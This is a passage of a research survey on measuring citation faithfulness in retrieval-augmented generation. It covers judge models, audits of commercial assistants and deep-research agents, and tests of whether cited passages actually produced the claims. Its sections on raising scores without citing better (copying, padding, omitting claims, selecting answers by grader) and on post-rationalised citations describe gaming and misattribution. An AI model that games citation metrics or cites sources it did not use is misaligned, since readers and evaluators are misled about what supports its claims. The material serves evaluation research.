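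An evaluator can instead measure the judge's errors on examples with trusted labels. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. It will accept 57 + 12 = 69 claims, so the measured support rate will be 69%. Knowing both acceptance rates, the evaluator can recover the true figure: (0.69 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues have released answers, human judgments and software for testing judges of cited RAG answers. TREC Auto-Judge, a shared test of such judges, accepted entries until October 2026.

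### Better passages left uncited

None of these scores account for better sources that the system retrieved but didn't cite. Xu and colleagues object to them for this reason, so their alternative, CiteEval, uses every retrieved passage.

They tested it on 1,200 answers from four models. Three annotators read each answer with its ten retrieved passages, marked which citations they would remove or add, and then rated each sentence's citations from 1 to 5. These edits show how often the objection applies. In 67.8% of their decisions, annotators kept a citation. In 1.3%, they removed a relevant citation because a better source was available, and in 1.4% they added such a replacement. In another 6.7%, they added a source to make an already supported sentence more credible. They added missing evidence more often, in 11.3% of decisions, but a support test would usually catch those sentences because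 their citations don't fully support them.

So the objection is correct in principle, but the problem it raises affected few citations in this test. It could matter more on the open web, because about a third of the test questions came with passages from Wikipedia alone, where sources seldom differ much in credibility.

CiteEval's automatic version, which uses GPT-4o, matched the human ratings much better than AutoAIS did. For single sentences, its correlation was 0.731, against 0.409 for AutoAIS recall (1 would be a perfect linear match). The annotators had followed CiteEval's own rating guidelines, which gives CiteEval an advantage over a metric designed only to test whether sources support the text. Cases where a better source went uncited were too rare to explain much of the gap. Part of the gap comes from CiteEval's step of identifying sentences that need no citation, because its scores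 matched the human ratings much less closely without that step.

Uncited sentences also make the task easier, because a missing citation is obvious. When Xu and colleagues counted only sentences with citations, the correlations with human ratings fell to 0.469 for CiteEval and 0.227 for AutoAIS, so neither metric was close to replacing human raters on those sentences.

CiteEval can also miss invented facts with irrelevant citations. Under its guidelines, a factual statement that no retrieved passage supports counts as the model's own knowledge, and annotators don't rate its citations, so the sentence can drop out of the score. Only 3.1% of sentences fell into this class, which also includes harmless linking phrases. But a test of citation faithfulness should catch invented facts with citations attached, so CiteEval can supplement a support score but shouldn't replace one.

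### Raising the score without citing better

A system can get a nearly perfect citation score by copying. When Gao and colleagues used the top retrieved passage as the whole answer, citing itself, both recall and precision were 99.4%. This answer scored only 20.8 on ALCE's separate measure of fluency, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's normal answers. Copying only the first two sentences of the passage scored 98.7% on citations and 67.2 on fluency, so only the correctness measure still showed a problem. The short extract contained 18.9% of the expected answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's normal answers.

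Liu and colleagues found that when Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of *society*, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. Its citations were precise, but the answer was of little use. Across the four commercial systems they tested, those with higher citation precision had lower helpfulness ratings (a correlation of −0.96). Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the Bing Chat example shows why citation scores should be paired with a measure of usefulness.

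A system can also raise its score by padding its answer with cited restatements of the question. Suppose the four-sentence answer about Norway began with "Countries competed for medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics" and "One country won the most medals at those Games", each citing the 2022 table. Under ALCE, recall would rise from 2/4 to 4/6, precision from 3/4 to 5/6, and F1 from 0.6 to 0.74, though the reader would learn nothing more. The rules of Liu and colleagues and of TREC have the same weakness. CiteEval leaves restatements out of the score. This is better than the approach of LQAC, another metric that Xu and colleagues examined. LQAC gives full marks to any sentence that needs no citation, so long answers full of such sentences score well. Only 0.6% of the sentences in Xu and colleagues' data were restatements, so padding is mainly a concern if developers start training systems to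 maximise the score.

A system can also raise its scores by making fewer claims. If the system deleted its third and fourth sentences about Norway, recall, precision and F1 would all be 1. Recall doesn't reflect the omission because it is divided by the number of sentences in the answer. ALCE compensates by checking the answer against a list of expected facts, and RAGTIME checks reports against questions that a good report should answer. Liu and colleagues relied on ratings of helpfulness, which are probably a weaker safeguard. When Gao and colleagues collected similar ratings, all their systems scored between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 on one set of questions, despite differences in accuracy. CiteEval has no check for omissions. Longer answers can also score well. In one TREC 2024 ranking, the top system's answers averaged fewer than five sentences, while the runner-up's averaged more than thirteen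 and scored almost as well.

TREC 2024's judges read only the first citation in each sentence, so a system could add nineteen useless ones after it without losing precision. ALCE would penalize the extra citations, and CiteEval's annotators could delete them as misleading or redundant.

The hardest way of inflating a citation score to detect is using the grader to choose the answer. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, ALCE's recall score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6, so the citations improved about half as much as the metric indicated.

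*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar problem at TREC 2025. Its researchers used a judge model to filter out weak citations before submitting their answers. In the RAGTIME track, this raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the version of their method. In the separate RAG track, human assessors gave their methods weighted precision scores between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks used different questions and scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the human assessors still found differences between methods that the automatic score rated as almost equally perfect. Scoring the answers with a different judge model would only partly solve the problem, because Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o often agreed with each other when they disagreed with the human judges.

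## How often cited sources fail to support the claims

Liu and colleagues audited four commercial systems in 2023, including Bing Chat, and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed a source. The other 48.5% includes sentences with no citation. *Verified Misguidance*, a study of misleading citations, incorrectly describes 51.5% as a share of *cited* statements.

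Wu and colleagues (2025) examined medical answers from seven language models. According to the summary of their results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Newer systems have replaced the ones in both audits. Later studies cover models up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also have successors by now. But these studies count failures differently, so comparing their results can't show whether citations are improving.

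### News and web search

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists judged, among other things, whether the sources supported the claims, and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

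Gemini's figure is high partly because 42% of its answers linked to no specific page, which the journalists counted as a sourcing problem. Many of its answers also credited a broadcaster in the text but linked to a different source or to none. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The 31% therefore doesn't measure how often cited pages failed to support claims.

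Some cited sources did fail to support the claims, though. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news programme, had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited contained no such description. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, yet concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

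In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its first round of testing to 37% in the later one. That measure also covers accuracy and missing context, so it doesn't show how much the citations improved.

*Verified Misguidance* covers many more citations. Its researchers gave each of ten models from five providers the same 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities. These communities cover subjects that call for expertise and in which companies have something to sell. GPT-4o mini graded 761,495 of the models' citations from 1 to 5 on how faithfully the sentence reflected the cited page. The researchers counted scores of 1 or 2 as failures, and 30.6% of the citations failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

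Most citations were either fully supported or, in the researchers' term, fully fabricated. "Fabricated" is too strong, because the judge saw only the cited page. A system could have found the claim on another page and cited the wrong one.

The researchers separately graded whether each citation's type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. 27.1% of citations failed this test. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of all citations and company websites 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research.

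Models that chose suitable sources did not necessarily represent them accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources least often, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. On high-stakes subjects such as health, law and money, most models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often. Misrepresentation depended much more on the model than on the question.

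The researchers suspect that the providers' search systems explain most of this, because differences between providers account for 88% of the variation in misrepresentation and 96% of the variation in unsuitable sources. That is plausible for unsuitable sources but less convincing for misrepresentation, because models from the same provider probably also have similar training. Two Perplexity models used the same search system, yet the one that reasons before answering misrepresented 18.0% of its sources and the other misrepresented 34.1%.

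Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, also found that better retrieval is not enough to make citations reliable. They asked four models 500 biomedical questions and supplied three or five PubMed abstracts with each. Only 27–41% of the citations supported their sentences. When the models instead received documents already known to be the right ones, their answers improved, but their citations did not improve substantially. The citations were graded by an NLI model, a type of model that handles partial support badly, so the true support rate may have been higher. The comparison between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the rate, since the same grader scored both.

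### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent runs many searches and combines the results into a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and Laban, 2025) reported citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarizes two other tests. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

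*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions, some from DeepResearch Bench. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but pages supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. A reader who only skimmed the linked pages would usually notice nothing wrong.

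Newer models sometimes had lower support rates than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 76.8%, but its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, below GPT-5.2's 58.8%. Claude Sonnet improved from 51.8% in version 4.5 to 58.7% in version 4.6.

These figures probably overstate the failures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own, whether or not it was meant to cover them. The software also checked each source separately, so a sentence that properly combined two sources could fail twice.

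Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agents could search. With a limit of 2 tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported the agents' claims 79% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, the rates fell to 17% and 58%, though the pages stayed relevant as the limit rose. The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of. Another possible reason is that agents that read more pages write more sentences combining several sources, which the scoring penalizes.

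In *Verified Misguidance*, answers with more citations were slightly less likely to misrepresent a given source. The failure rate was 33.7% in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in those with more than twenty. This doesn't contradict the search experiment, because a model can cite many sources without searching much, and the comparison mixed different models and questions.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems to find where the errors arise. In each, one agent condenses web pages, another writes notes and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, so that they did not attribute an earlier agent's mistakes to a later one.

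Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sampled sentences, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system that summarized all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were claims that its material did not support. In the rest, the material contained the claim, but the orchestrator relied on a note without a citation, dropped the citation or left out a necessary source, so readers can't check those claims either.

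The study used only 20 research tasks, and the judge model's labels matched the human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. Citation recall rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers either told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information or gave it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes.

### Why the rates differ

The audits disagree partly because they count different things:

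| Study | What the study counted | Grader | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences that needed a source | People | 48.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole responses | Judge model | 50–90% |
| EBU | Whole answers, including those without sources | Journalists | 31% |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Citations | Judge model | 30.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Citations | NLI model | 59–73% |
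| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence-citation pairs from commercial models | Judge model | 23–61% |

An answer fails if any of its statements is unsupported, so the failure rate is higher for answers than for statements. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, about 83% of five-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same answers. Claude Sonnet's answers in *Verified Misguidance* averaged 12.7 citations, and 13.1% of the citations misrepresented their source. If those failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, 83% of answers would contain at least one, but only 62.9% did.

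How strictly support is defined can matter even more. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support every claim with a quotation, and a judge model checked each claim against its quotations alone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same when partial support counted, at 97.7% and 98.3% of claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, compared with 75.6% of GPT-5.4's.

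In one claim, Opus 5 recommended advising a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation mentioned the dose and the condition but not when to start. In most partial failures, the claim similarly included one detail that was missing from the quotation.

The quotations Opus 5 cited didn't fully support 63% of its claims, but it hadn't necessarily made those claims up. A judge model searched the guideline sections Opus 5 had read and found the missing evidence for many of the partly supported claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. If Opus 5 had cited whole sections instead of short quotations, the same answers would have scored far better, but readers would have had more text to search. The test was still easy, because the researchers had written the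 questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there.

The effect of subject area is less clear. Two of the worst results come from medicine, but Ma and colleagues used a harsh grader for one, and Wu and colleagues counted whole responses for the other. *Verified Misguidance* found that question type had little effect on misrepresentation. DRACO's grading rules carry the heaviest penalties in medicine and law, so low scores in those fields could partly reflect the rules.

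The task may matter more. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. They asked for a quotation from each article with its page number. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied 100 exact quotations, all with the right page number. Claude Code, running Opus 5, supplied 101 exact quotations but gave the wrong page for three. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the right page for only 42 of the 94 it copied exactly.

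However, copying is much easier than interpretation. The same tools treated 40–79% of the articles that mention the plume only in passing as if they discussed it in depth. When the tools wrote literature reviews, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article when it actually came from a referee's comments on the manuscript. No citation check would have caught another error. One review described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is of warm, dry air. The study did not measure what share of the reviews' claims had support, so it can't be compared directly with the other audits.

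Finally, *Verified Misguidance* collected 1,271,046 citations but could grade only 60% of them, mostly because websites blocked its software or pages failed to load. The overall failure rate would have been 18% if every ungraded citation had supported its sentence, and 58% if none had. The paper calls its rates conservative because the blocked pages were often forums. That is a fair argument about unsuitable sources but not about unsupported sentences, because a forum post can support a sentence as well as any other page.

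Between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source for the question, at an address that had been shut down months earlier.

### Whether readers notice

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share who check claims against the linked sources may be even smaller, because someone can follow a link just to read more.

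A reader who checks only one citation can easily miss a misrepresented source. In *Verified Misguidance*, about one in eight of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented the source, but nearly two-thirds of its answers contained at least one such citation. Readers can also tell little from the answer itself. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and never misrepresented it, while Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80–100% of those citations.

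*Verified Misguidance* cites *Search Arena* and *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) for the finding that more citations increase readers' trust, whether or not the sources support the claims. However, in the paper's own audit, answers with more than twenty citations misrepresented each source only slightly less often than answers with one to five, and a larger share of their sources were unsuitable (31.7% compared with 22.4%).

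In the EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research but did not support the claims. Perplexity attached nine links from the Belgian broadcaster VRT to an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The others included a 2012 article about mumps. Yet in a BBC survey published alongside the study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

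## Whether the cited source produced the claim

A citation can pass a support check even if the claim did not come from the cited source. A model may answer from parametric memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. The passage supports the claim, so ALCE would give the citation full credit.

In their December 2024 preprint, Wallat and colleagues argue that such a citation is not faithful. Their definition has three conditions:

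- The system retrieved the cited document.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document causally affected the claim.

The third condition concerns whether the claim came from the cited source or from the model's memory. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), keeps all three conditions but applies them to the restated claim instead of the answer's exact wording.

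In their example about the capital of Germany, suppose the system has retrieved a document that names Berlin as the capital as well as the one about Berlin's night-life. There are three ways it might cite them:

| Where the answer came from | Document cited | Does the document support the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document about the capital | The same document | Yes | Faithful |
| Memory | The document about the capital, because it agrees | Yes | Post-rationalised but correct |
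| Memory | The night-life document, because it contains "Berlin" | No | Post-rationalised and wrong |

The answer and citation are the same in the first two rows, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by reading the output. A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. A passage stating that Bonn is no longer the capital might lead a model to answer "Berlin", but it doesn't establish that Berlin is the capital.

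Causal influence is hard to establish when either the document or the model's memory would have been enough to produce the answer. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to have caused it. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is abstract and propose two observable signs of a faithful citation. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its answer or reach the same answer another way. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

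### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues looked for the second sign in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They used 1,444 questions from real users and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
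2. The researchers copied the cited words to the end of another passage. In this case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for the same words.

In the *Rocky* case, the model cited a passage about Nixon that ended with an actor's name, alongside the two passages it had cited before. The name's appearance there is no evidence of who was in *Rocky*, so the model had probably just matched the words.

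The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage. They discarded cases in which the new answer no longer contained the original statement, which left these results:

| Passage that received the words | Cases | Altered passage cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 | 55% |

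The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. Some ordinary passages, such as the night-life document, also mention an answer without supporting it, but the experiment didn't measure how often models cite such passages.

The test also can't show that an answer came from memory. Command R+ might have taken "Carl Weathers" from the two genuine passages and then added a third citation because the words matched. The third citation would still be careless, but the answer would have come from the documents.

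The researchers gave the model each altered passage alone to check that it didn't contain the answer. For the relevant but uncited group, the model produced the original statement in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages were therefore not enough to produce the answer. But the researchers had expected almost no successes with the altered passages and more than 111 with the original ones, so the model's answers were unstable even without planting.

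Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. When they planted four words in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

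In one case, Qwen named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model would have cited each passage without the planted words. This control is most clearly needed for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79–90% of these passages somewhere in the answer, but this doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11–20%. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, because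 removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, as they ran it, always gives the same answer to the same input.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but this figure, like the 57%, is the share of citations that a planted phrase could move.

The researchers also acknowledge another explanation for the moved citations. A model told to use only the passages might cite an altered one to follow that instruction, because the passage now contains the planted words. The cartoon summary already mentions the Joker, and with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, it comes close to naming the actor. This may also be why Command R+ cited altered passages much more often when they were relevant, since a stray name looks more like an answer in a passage about the right subject.

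### Changing a value in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers come from memory. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, works like this:

1. Ask a question and find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false number in every passage.
3. Ask the question again.
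4. If the answer gives the false number, label the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, label it as coming from memory. Discard answers that give neither.

When the researchers changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. The answer was wrong, but it came from the passages. When they changed the Seljuk Empire's starting year to 1866, the same model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two passages that no longer contained it.

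The share of claims from memory is the number of answers that kept the original value, divided by the number that gave either value. For Qwen2.5-7B this was 35 ÷ 426, or 8.2%. Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 800 questions each:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 8.2% |
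| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, but Llama did so at nearly twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation.

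The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the dates:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model not to date a medieval empire to 1866. Abbas and colleagues accept this and suggest that their method measures resistance to contradicting evidence as much as provenance. The smallest change to a date gives the best measure of provenance, because a date that is off by a few years is seldom implausible.

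Even then, the test doesn't show where the original answer came from. A model might have read 1037 in the unaltered passages and used its memory only when the new date conflicted with it, or it might equally have answered from memory at first and followed the passages only once they disagreed. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. With unaltered passages, those 191 answers could have come from memory or from the passages. The true share of claims from memory could therefore be much higher than 8.2%, or somewhat lower.

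In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date from the passages along with the date from its memory and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The researchers had not planned for these answers and count them as coming from the context. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These answers are probably the most useful to readers because they reveal the conflict.

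An early version of the method produced rates that were too high because Abbas and colleagues had changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", for example, might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the method labelled the answer as coming from memory. The researchers discovered the problem when people checked the labels and 15 of their 18 disagreements had this cause. The researchers then changed the titles too and dropped questions that contained the value. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%, and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%.

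In a second check, on Qwen2.5-14B, the majority verdict of three annotators matched the corrected label in 82.8% of cases. In most of the other cases, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, but the annotators thought the answer came from memory.

The rates also apply only to claims that contain a suitable number, and they vary with the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

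### The mismatch that NLI models missed

Abbas and colleagues next tested whether a support check could pick out the claims from memory. They used an NLI model to score how well the passages supported each claim. A claim from memory scored lower than a claim from the context 45% to 55% of the time across the six models, no better than chance (50%). Three other NLI models also failed to separate the claims reliably.

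According to the paper, a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so a post-rationalised citation "does entail the claim it carries". This reasoning is sound for ordinary passages. In the Berlin example, even a perfect support check would pass the document about the capital whether or not the model had used it.

But the researchers had altered every passage in the experiment to remove the original value. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the value the model gave, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the context did. The NLI model still gave the claims from memory a higher average support score than the claims from the context, 0.329 compared with 0.214, even though a sentence dating the Seljuk Empire to 1037, for example, doesn't match a passage that gives 1866. A program that searched the cited passage for the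 number would have caught all 35 claims from memory and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the claims from the context.

The chance-level result is therefore evidence that these NLI models miss wrong numbers, not that support checks can't detect answers a language model gave from memory. An accurate check would catch such an answer whenever the cited document contradicts it, and would miss it only when the document agrees with the language model's memory, which is also when a miss does the reader the least harm.

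### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and see whether its behaviour changes.

In one run, the document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for the capital of Uganda. In the other, the question was the same but the document was an unrelated sentence with the same structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After giving the answer, the model tended to open a citation bracket in the first run and to end the sentence in the second. Van Dort and Heuss measured this preference as the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. They then calculated how much of the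 difference between the runs each patch restored:

effect of a patch = (patched − unrelated) ÷ (relevant − unrelated)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's values into the unrelated run raises the preference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half the difference.

The most revealing position was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these values record whether the same name appeared in the document. Later parts of the model use this signal. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no component could produce a citation on its own.

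The internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation, although some of the final processing happens there. They should have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. The researchers also found that strengthening the components relevant to citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

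This is good evidence that matching names contributes to citing. It doesn't show that a matching name is enough, because the document that mentioned Uganda also contained the answer. Testing a sentence about Uganda's lakes would have separated the two explanations. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how far answering and citing overlap, and they studied only one small model. Their result fits the Heath Ledger case, where the cartoon summary and the question both mentioned the Joker.

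A model can draw on memory and still cite correctly. *FACTUM* (2026) found that correct citations came with strong activity in the feed-forward layers, the main route by which a model applies stored knowledge. This may be because background knowledge helps a model recognize which passage supports a claim.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, classifiers that read a model's internal values, to predict whether an answer came from memory or context. When the passages were unrelated to the question, the probes classified 92% of answers as coming from memory. When the model could have answered from either memory or context, they classified 87.1% as coming from context. If the same holds for the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, most of the ambiguous answers came from the passages. But the 87.1% can't be checked, because nobody knows the true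 source of an answer when both were available.

### Removing parts of the context

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the context influenced an answer. The simplest, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score = log(probability with all passages) − log(probability without this passage)

If removing a passage cuts the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage's score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39. But if a second passage contains the same fact, the probability might fall only to 0.78, for a score of 0.03. The removed passage would then appear almost irrelevant, even if the model had used it.

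Leave-one-out needs a separate calculation for every passage or sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer. It removes random groups of sentences, records how likely the original answer is each time, and fits a simple model that gives every sentence a weight. Most weights are at or near zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves computation in other ways, such as substituting a smaller model, which makes the scores less accurate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to the model a good approximation requires.

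In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this kind of attribution contributive because it looks for what led to a statement, whereas corroborative attribution looks for sources that support it. Contributive methods are especially useful for finding mistakes. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for support may find nothing, but ContextCite can identify the misread sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and when these changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

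If a claim came from the model's memory, ContextCite should attribute it to no part of the context. Abbas and colleagues found that the method couldn't distinguish such claims from others. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 50.7%, where 50% is chance, and leave-one-out scored 54–67% across the six models. Their explanation is that removing a passage has little effect if other passages or the model's memory contain the same fact, regardless of which source the model used. The low scores may also be partly due to errors in the value-substitution labels, which the comparison treats as correct.

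*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to identify answers that come from the model's memory. It ignores negative scores, divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores, and counts a passage as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Because the shares add up to one, the largest is always at least 1/k, so the method can attribute an answer entirely to memory only if no passage has a positive score. For example, if three passages score 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the first has a share of 0.75 and counts as a source, although removing it barely changes the answer.

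The best detector in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues examined only the disputed number, measuring how much the passages changed the model's predictions there. It scored 79% on average, probably because a passage that repeats a date has little effect on a model that can already produce it from memory. For the same reason, the detector mainly picks up whether the model could have produced a claim from memory, rather than whether it did. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without passages, the detector's score fell to 65%. Even among the claims the detector rated most suspicious, no more than 45% came from memory on any model, so most warnings to readers would have been false alarms.

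### Does provenance matter if the source supports the claim?

People often write from memory and look up a reference afterwards. If the reference supports the sentence, readers have no reason to complain, and it isn't obvious why a model should meet a stricter standard. For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend that systems add or verify citations after drafting the answer. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, so a system that adds them could fail their test even if every source supported its claim.

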